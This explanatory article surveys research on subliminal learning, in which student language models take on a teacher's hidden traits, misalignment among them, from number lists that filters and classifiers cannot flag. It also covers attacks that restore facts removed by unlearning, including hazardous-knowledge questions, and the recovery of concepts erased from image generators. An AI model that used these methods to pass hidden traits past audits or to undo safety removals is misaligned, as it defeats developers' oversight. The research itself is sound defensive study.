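Distillation is training one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. In the basic experiment, both start as copies of the same model, but only the teacher receives a *system prompt*, an instruction that precedes the user's message, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

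A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the preference. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the main result for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Li, Ying and colleagues later used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), as did van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

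| Model | Teacher's preference | Control student names it | Teacher's student names it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | An animal or tree | 12% | Over 60% | Cloud and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cats | 2.9% | 91.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Donald Trump | 0.06% | 78% | van der Weijden and colleagues |

Before any training, Qwen chose cats 3.1% of the time, so training on ordinary numbers made almost no difference.

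Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also produced harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, another public model. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, for example when it was the elephant, dog or tiger.

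### Why the starting weights matter

The clearest test of different starting weights uses a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to read digits using only the ten. The student then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, so it never trains on a digit or a label. In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the teacher's starting weights read 75% of digits correctly. A student with different starting weights read 9.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

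Language models show a similar pattern, but with exceptions. Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small gradient step, Δ_S, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. J is a matrix that records how much each of those outputs changes when each weight changes. From the restatement of the theorem by Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, it follows that

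Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

where η is a positive step size and JΔ_T is the change in the outputs that the student copies. Unless that change is zero, the student's weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did. If the teacher's shift was itself a small gradient step towards loving owls, the student's step also leads towards loving owls, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

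A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated output. Both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. The model's liking for owls is a + b, and its output on a number task is 2a − b. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.1. A student that copies only this output, with a step size of 0.2, raises a by 0.04 and lowers b by 0.02, so its liking for owls rises by 0.02. In a student with a different network, where the number output is b − 2a, copying the same teacher output would lower a by 0.04 and raise b by 0.02, so its liking for owls would fall.

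The theorem doesn't specify how large the effect will be. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained students to copy only its outputs on handwritten digits. A small conventional network acquired about 41% of the teacher's error rate, while two networks designed for images acquired almost none.

The theorem also covers only one step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the digit task through a whole training run. On 78% of steps, copying the extra outputs also moved the student towards reading digits better. The copying and digit-reading directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical. When they removed the shared component from each step, the student's accuracy on digits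 fell from 55% to 10%, but it still copied the extra outputs just as well. In this task, a very slight alignment over many steps was enough to cause the transfer.

### Information that only some readers can decode

Deleting every mention of owls removes the encoding that people can read, but leaves another in the choice of numbers. Decoding it requires information about how the numbers relate to the preference for owls, and that information is in the model's weights. A reader without those weights may learn almost nothing from the same lists that give a copy of the teacher a strong preference.

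Attempts to detect the trait in the data have mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data and also put examples in a prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A stronger classifier might do better, since the student does pick up a difference during training.

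The numbers could still have a hidden meaning. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If transfer depended on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights matter, although noise might also make a student's preferences easier to change.

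A similar effect, *phantom transfer*, has a more ordinary explanation. The teacher answers everyday instructions, and a language model that knows the teacher's preference removes any answer that hints at it. The preference can still pass to a student, even one with a different base model. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find traces of the preference by reading the filtered answers. A better filter might therefore stop phantom transfer, but a filter that looks for meaning would find no trace of a preference in the numbers.

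### Copying a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal representations to push its behaviour towards something, such as talking about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector and that the student learns to imitate it.

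Researchers calculated the average change that the system prompt made to the teacher's representations. When they cancelled this change while the teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Training on data from the prompted teacher without this cancellation changed the students' representations in a similar direction, and undoing the change in that direction removed over half of the preference.

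The theory also helps predict which preferences will transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not make the original model prefer those animals, and none of the four preferences passed to students. The theory also suggests why transfer fails between models, since a vector for cats has arbitrary side effects on numbers that differ from one model to another.

Hadley and Gultepe dispute this account. They found the expected vector in students whose teachers they had steered directly, but not in students whose teachers had a system prompt. However, the two teams were looking for different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe made theirs from requests such as "Tell me about" a given animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt itself. A student could copy the system prompt's effect without resembling the vector made from those requests.

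Hadley and Gultepe's attempt to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers also failed, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The teams used different models, so both results may be right. Blank and colleagues accept that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Dependence on the fine-tuning method

Most of the language-model experiments used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix. *Full fine-tuning* changes all the weights directly.

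In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. The original GPT-4.1 result doesn't show whether transfer can occur under full fine-tuning, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

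Other results show that "artifact" is too strong. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt, and the preference survived full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 number sequences gained nearly as much at rank 256 as at rank 8, and some of the effect remained under full fine-tuning.

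Feng and colleagues found that the earlier comparison was flawed because the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on the rank. Once they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, with no peak in the middle. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But a larger number of distinct examples strengthened transfer, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank 2 to acquire the preference.

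LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much more efficient, but the effect doesn't depend on it. The 87% is close to a best case, because Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer. They also found that penalizing large departures from the original weights, which developers might do to prevent side effects, strengthened the transfer.

### Fragile effects that tests can miss

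Small changes in the prompt can hide an acquired preference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9% with Qwen's usual system prompt.

This fragility makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it also makes the trait easy to overlook. A developer who tested this student only with Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that it had learned nothing about wolves. Direct questions can also fail to reveal a trait. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but brought up the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

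A student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared how much the probabilities of 30 possible answers rose after training. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". Some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one in 75% of cases, compared with the 97% expected by chance with 30 answers. Still, a test for only the teacher's exact preference could miss much of what the student learned.

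### Filters that don't look for meaning

*Data attribution* estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a chosen behaviour, whatever the data is about. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three models, with three animals each. They used the attribution scores to remove either whole examples or single tokens.

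The results were inconsistent. With the best method and a teacher that preferred dogs, training on the top-scoring 10% of tokens was enough to give Qwen2.5-3B the full preference, and removing high-scoring tokens weakened the preference. The same method separated the data much less clearly for elephants. When the researchers scored whole examples for OLMo-3-7B, all the methods were close to useless except on dogs.

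Filtering *divergence tokens* worked better overall. These are the tokens, about a tenth of the data, where teachers with different preferences would have written a different token. But finding them requires building comparable teachers with other preferences, and attribution requires the user to specify the behaviour to look for, so neither method is a general way to search for unknown traits.

The right model can sometimes decode the data without that knowledge. Morgulis and Hewitt froze a model's weights and trained a single steering vector on numbers from a steered teacher. The trained vector closely matched the teacher's, and when they added it to the model, another model could describe the bias from the answers. This method is promising for audits, but Hadley and Gultepe's failure with prompted teachers suggests that it won't find every trait.

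Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Shuffling does no harm when the numbers are random, but it would ruin code or a mathematical solution.

### The risk in ordinary training

The evidence is strongest for cases where a developer has one model write data and then uses LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the same base model on it. The fine-tuned model may acquire some of the first model's traits even if the developer removes every mention of them from the data. This is a realistic way to train a model, but the number experiments make transfer unusually easy because a single teacher with an exaggerated preference writes all the fine-tuning data.

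There is less evidence that complex or dangerous traits transfer. Morgulis and Hewitt describe the misalignment that students acquired in earlier work as modest and general, not a specific harmful aim. It is also unclear how well traits transfer during large-scale pretraining. Pretraining changes all the weights, which weakened transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but it also uses far more data, which strengthened transfer.

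The simplest precaution is to choose a student with a different base model, which removes most of the transfer through numbers. This doesn't give the same protection against phantom transfer, where the filtered text still contains traces of the preference that other models can learn from.

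## Facts and images unlearned after training

A developer can filter training text only before training. If a company later finds that its model outputs a customer's address or gives dangerous advice, retraining without the text responsible may cost too much. *Unlearning* methods are instead meant to change the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without damaging anything else.

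### Three ways to unlearn

Most methods need a forget set D_f, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set D_r, which contains examples of what it should keep. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the typical objective as

L = L_forget(D_f) + λ L_retain(D_r)

Training adjusts the weights to minimize L. The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second falls as it gets better on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

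The simplest forget term reverses ordinary training. Normally, each step makes the training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* makes the text in the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point, so it can wreck the model if it runs too long. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as the text becomes unlikely. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting that the developer chooses, the forget term is

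L_forget = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

This method multiplies each gradient ascent step by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as it was.

A second family of unlearning methods scrambles the model's representations of text in the forget set. RMU, which served earlier as a baseline for filtering, minimises ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the model's representation of a token, u is a random direction and c is a chosen size. Text on the unwanted subject then produces nearly the same meaningless vector regardless of what it says. A related method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers to be perpendicular to their original values.

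The third family edits chosen weights. To use a *task vector*, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, records how much each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original model's weights. WAGLE applies gradient-based unlearning only to the most influential weights. Other methods calculate the edit directly from a formula.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

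Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forgotten facts may teach them again, just as it can teach a model a subject that was filtered from its training data. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests unlearning on facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. After unlearning all the facts, the model is fine-tuned on four fifths of them (set T) and tested on the rest (set V). Since T contains no information about V, any improvement on V must come from information still in the weights.

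Their definition of removal uses mutual information. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning truly removed that fact, the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, in a world where the answer was 1949. With θ for the trained weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer, the condition is

I(U(θ);Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so accuracy on V serves as a substitute. As with other recovery tests, a low score doesn't prove that the information is gone.

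Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, and put 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. In the main comparison, accuracy on retained material could fall by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They summarised each result as a *recovery rate*:

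recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

Every recovery rate was above 88% for facts the model had learned in pretraining, which were tested with the historical dates, hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 52.8% after the attack. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the unlearned model would still have regained 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

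Stronger unlearning didn't remove the facts. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%, yet accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the facts stayed in the weights.

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught the model birth years for people with randomly generated names, then trained it to unlearn them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so little of the information can have remained after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Real dates also appear in many documents and connect to many other facts, which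 may give a model more ways to store them. A benchmark of invented facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

Retraining on T might miss facts that are hidden one by one, since recovering some need not recover the rest. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained hidden information. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then removed some of those birth years by training only the second half. They also made it keep other people's birth years, so it could not just suppress all birth years. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the hidden birth years from 35% after unlearning to 83%.

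The test would probably still fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. It also requires independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Newer methods on the same test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the high recovery rates. A model's representations vary a lot in a few dominant directions, which many inputs share, and only slightly in the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. Retraining on T restores them, often by more than 90%, and this helps with V because V depends on the same directions. With some simplifying assumptions, they derived that n steps of retraining undo a share of the change in each direction equal to roughly

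1 − exp(−cσ²n)

where σ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If retraining has undone 90% of the change in one direction, it will have undone only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions from the representations before calculating the forget term. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from each weight update. These are the results for Llama 3.1 (8B) on questions about computer security:

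| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining on T | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not reported | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

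With the best combination, the retrained model had about a fifth of the original's advantage over guessing, compared with about nine tenths for RMU, and it lost almost no general knowledge. But most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU alone made little difference. The formula also predicts only slower recovery in the minor directions, so a longer attack might bring back more. Xiao and colleagues argue that it would not, because the corrections needed in those directions differ from example to example and cancel out.

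*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports even stronger resistance for a method called JensUn. After the model had unlearned facts on five topics, the researchers retrained it on two of the topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered three correctly after 200 steps of retraining, eight after 600 and nine after 1,000. This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can come close to removal, although the test was small and the score was still rising slowly.

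Recovery rates from different studies are not always comparable. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), for example, divides the accuracy that one unlearned model regains by the accuracy that another regains. A rate of 50% there means the first model regained half as much accuracy as the second, but the amount it regained could be large or small.

### Facts that return after harmless training

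An attacker can recover unlearned facts without already having some of them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers took a model trained on Harry Potter material and made it unlearn that material by training it on substitute answers. They then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it.

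They found a similar result with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Training on questions that mentioned only one of an author's books brought back the title of another. In both experiments, the missing name or title returned in more than 70% of attempts after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

Even fine-tuning on general-purpose data can restore unlearned facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that scored zero on the forgotten facts after unlearning. Most of them recovered some of the knowledge after fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions. A company that customises an unlearned model for customer service could therefore partly undo the unlearning by accident.

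The usual explanation was that training on related text helps the model recover what it had unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the main evidence for this, a benchmark called BLUR. The more relevant sets of text in BLUR could be larger, so a single pass through them gave the model more training. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for every set and took the best result from any point in training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

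They proposed that shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic, and tested this with TOFU. The model unlearned everything about ten authors, and the target was its ability to give their full names. One set of retraining questions was about the same authors but asked for other details, such as a birthplace. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To compare the wording of two sentences, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

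similarity = 1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence

The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for questions about other details of the same authors. They also restored far more of the forgotten names, even though they did not contain those names and the questions about birthplaces did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored some names within a few steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

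Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to which part of each answer the model had unlearned. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a standard phrase and a name. Unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name because the phrase occurs in many answers in the forget set. Training the model on answers that used the same phrase for other authors restored the phrase, and the name came back with it.

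The suggested remedy is to reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, none of the names returned. The model also forgot faster, which left less time for damage to other knowledge. Its answers about other authors matched the correct ones more closely, scoring 0.41 instead of 0.10 on one measure.

This is good evidence for TOFU, but TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive, and the model learned its facts in fine-tuning. The evidence from Harry Potter is much weaker, because the similarity scores were low and barely differed, at 0.19 for relevant text and 0.18 for the placeholder text. Shared structure also explains only how a suppressed fact becomes accessible again, since the name must have stayed in the weights for the phrase to bring it back.

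### Questions that need several steps

A fact can also leak through indirect questions, without further training. A model that no longer outputs the country Louis Joseph was a citizen of may still output the continent that country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of indirect question on three models. Most earlier benchmarks had used only direct questions or simple chains like this one.

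They measured *forget quality*, which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before. A score of 100% means the model gets every question wrong, and a negative score means it does better than before. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 (8B) on direct questions and three kinds of indirect question. Elimination questions require the model to rule out alternatives, and the last kind requires it to reason from a false consequence back to a false premise.

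| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | False consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 83% | 33% | 89% |
| NPO | 72% | 61% | 31% | 27% |
| Task vector | 59% | 64% | 35% | 28% |
| RMU | 22% | 33% | 81% | 11% |
| PALU | 21% | 11% | 79% | 15% |
| Attention shifting | 6% | −16% | 71% | −44% |

PALU mainly targets the first words of an answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set. No method did well on every kind of question. A developer who tested the task vector only with direct questions and chains would have greatly overestimated how much it suppressed.

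Some of this accuracy may come from guessing rather than from leakage of the forgotten fact. A model that had never learned Louis Joseph's nationality might still guess Europe from the name, and an elimination question may rule out enough options to make the answer obvious. Testing a model that had never seen the facts would show how much of the accuracy comes from such guesses. But the distinction may not matter for privacy, because a correct guess also reveals the fact.

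Qian and colleagues then tried three simple ways of recovering answers that the models had stopped giving. One was *quantisation*, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Unlearning often changes a weight so little that rounding cancels the change. If a weight goes from 0.42 to 0.44, for instance, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4. After gradient ascent or NPO, quantisation brought back 78% to 89% of the lost answers, depending on the model and the type of question. But a model unlearned with JensUn still scored zero after quantisation.

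The other two recovery methods were sampling less likely answers and repeating key words in the question. Across all three methods, the recovery rate was higher for indirect questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. Unlike Deeb and Roger's ratio, this rate is the share of successfully suppressed answers that came back.

### Facts that return after other edits

Deletion requests arrive one after another, so a company may need to edit the same model many times. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), Schessl erased three facts in turn from small models: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin. After each edit, he measured the model's loss on the first fact. A loss of L corresponds to a probability of e^−L for the right answer, averaged over its word fragments. These are the results for the smallest model, with half a billion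 parameters:

| Stage | Loss on the Eiffel Tower fact | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.05 | 95% |
| Eiffel Tower fact erased | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| Colosseum fact erased | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| Insulin fact erased | 4.85 | 0.8% |

The later edits made the right answer almost 60 times more likely, though still very unlikely. In a second model, the loss reached 13.20, then fell to 9.88 by the end. A third model changed little, but it had barely learned the fact to begin with.

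The effect resembles how other components compensate when researchers switch off part of a network, but Schessl didn't test that explanation. The edits to the smallest model were also strong enough to damage unrelated facts, and a damaged model may spread probability across more answers. If other cities also became more likely, the fact had not returned. The study used one set of facts and three small models, with no repeated runs, so its result is mainly a reason to repeat deletion tests after every later edit.

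### When forgetting is irreversible

Making a model forget something permanently is easy if its other abilities don't have to be preserved. Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether it ruins the model's other abilities. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, which they found the hardest kind to achieve.

They applied gradient ascent and related methods to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. A single deletion request caused a modest drop in accuracy that retraining mostly reversed. The table shows what happened after many requests:

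| Unlearning and retraining | Forget set: after unlearning | After retraining | Retain set: after unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent, small steps, retrained on the forget set | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, steps six times larger, retrained on the forget set | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| WAGLE, retrained on retained text | 37.8% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
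| WAGLE, retrained on unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Gradient ascent seemed to destroy the model at either step size, but the damage was permanent only with the larger steps. This difference was hard to predict from accuracy after unlearning, but it was visible in the model's internal representations. Their average distance from those of the original model, on a scale based on the two directions of greatest variation, was about 12 with small steps and 133 with large ones.

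Some of the recovery to 80% may come from relearning from the forget set. But accuracy also recovered almost completely on the retained text, which was not part of that retraining. This suggests that much of the damage was superficial.

WAGLE came closest to irreversible forgetting that leaves the rest of the model usable. However, accuracy on the retained text fell by 10 to 14 points, which many developers would find unacceptable. The retraining in those tests also excluded the forget set, whereas in the team's main experiments with other methods, retraining on a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues therefore call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible.

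### Concepts erased from image generators

Image generators have the same problem, but a person can see whether the removed content has returned. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, parts of the network called cross-attention layers connect the image to the words of the prompt. Developers erase a concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a trademarked character, to stop the model from generating it.

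*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. Some methods redirect the prompt. UCE uses a formula to change the cross-attention weights so that the word for the concept maps to something else, and ESD-x fine-tunes the same layers for a similar purpose. The model may still be able to draw the concept if something other than that word steers it there. Other methods, such as gradient ascent and task vectors, make images of the concept less likely however generation begins.

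The researchers erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back. In one test, software searched for an input that would produce the concept. In another, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the image. A classifier checked the results:

| Method | Concept appears with an ordinary prompt | With an optimised input | When finishing a started image | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
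|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but the other two tests show differences between them. The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Both tests supply some information about the concept, through the search or the unfinished image. That information can't fully explain the recovery, because the same tests recovered very little after gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing in general, which would lower its scores whether or not it had lost the concept.

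A later, larger audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested six erasure methods on each of 13 concepts, using 200 pairs of a prompt and a random starting point for each of the 78 combinations. In 21% of these 15,600 cases, the edited model still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt. The failure rate was about 25% after excluding cases that were unsuitable for the test, such as those where the original model had not drawn the concept either.

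One method, SPEED, accounted for almost a third of the failures and failed in 40% of its cases, compared with 11% for MACE. Van Gogh's style was the hardest concept to erase. These failure rates are much higher than those in Lu and colleagues' study, but the two audits used different prompts, concepts and detectors, and had only three methods in common.

Eleven combinations had too few successful erasures for further study. For the other 67, the researchers looked for internal features that responded to the concept in the original model and had weakened after erasure. They added a fixed vector built from those features to the edited model's representations while it generated an image. According to their detectors, this restored the concept in 40 of the 67. It worked for 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos.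 Random vectors of the same kind rarely had any effect.

The figure of 40 probably overestimates how often a concept survives. The researchers tried two ways of choosing where to add the vector and counted a combination if either worked. The vector also came from the original model, and could sometimes make the edited model draw the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. The vector may therefore have supplied what the erasure had removed.

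Some of the restored images were also poor matches. In two of the combinations involving the painter Georges Seurat, the detector had recognised his style in 94% and 78% of images. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, the rates fell to 19% and 22%, so the model had mostly regained the dots rather than his whole style. In a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in seven of 48 images, compared with none for random vectors, a smaller margin than the researchers had required in the main audit. People who looked at a separate sample judged that ten of 20 images showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, compared with one of 20 for random vectors.

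## What can be guaranteed about a removal, and at what cost

When a recovery test fails, either the target is gone or the test was too weak. A guarantee could settle the question before any test, because it would follow from the deletion method and hold against any later attack. Researchers have developed several kinds, from erasing the stored bytes to making recovery difficult. Each relies on an assumption about the target's other encodings, which is usually its weakest point.

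### Erasing the stored bytes

The weakest guarantee is that one particular stored copy no longer exists. Even this can take time, because some databases leave deleted data on disk until a later clean-up. Other copies may remain in caches, logs and summaries, and nobody can erase a copy without knowing where it is. A company therefore has to track how it uses each person's data to meet the definition in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). Some links are impossible to track. For example, if one customer types another's address into a complaint, a search of the second customer's account won't find it.

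A log can also keep part of the target by design. In an example from *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (2011), a ticket machine charges a card, writes the last four digits to a log and then overwrites the card number. The full number is gone, but the logged digits reduce the possible cards by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the clean-up can leave traces in activity logs and changes in system speed, so an observer may learn that someone deleted something, and when. They suggest handling requests in batches or adding dummy work to hide the real deletions.

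Erasing bytes does nothing about inference, as the salary table showed.

### Retraining without the item

A stronger guarantee is that the system ends up as if it had never held the item. A developer can achieve this for a trained model by deleting the item from the training data and retraining from scratch, which researchers call *exact unlearning*. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes retraining as the most straightforward way to give a provable guarantee, and proposes a version that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated).

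In SISA, the developer splits the data into parts, or shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. Deleting a record requires retraining only the model that saw it. The developer also adds each shard's data a slice at a time and saves the model before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last save before the deleted record was added. However, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), training the models separately can make the combined model worse at handling new data.

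The savings shrink when several records hold the target. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that simultaneous requests affecting several shards require a lot of computation. If a developer has 20 shards and assigns records to them at random, the average amount of retraining is as follows:

| Records that hold the target | Average share of shards to retrain |
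|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

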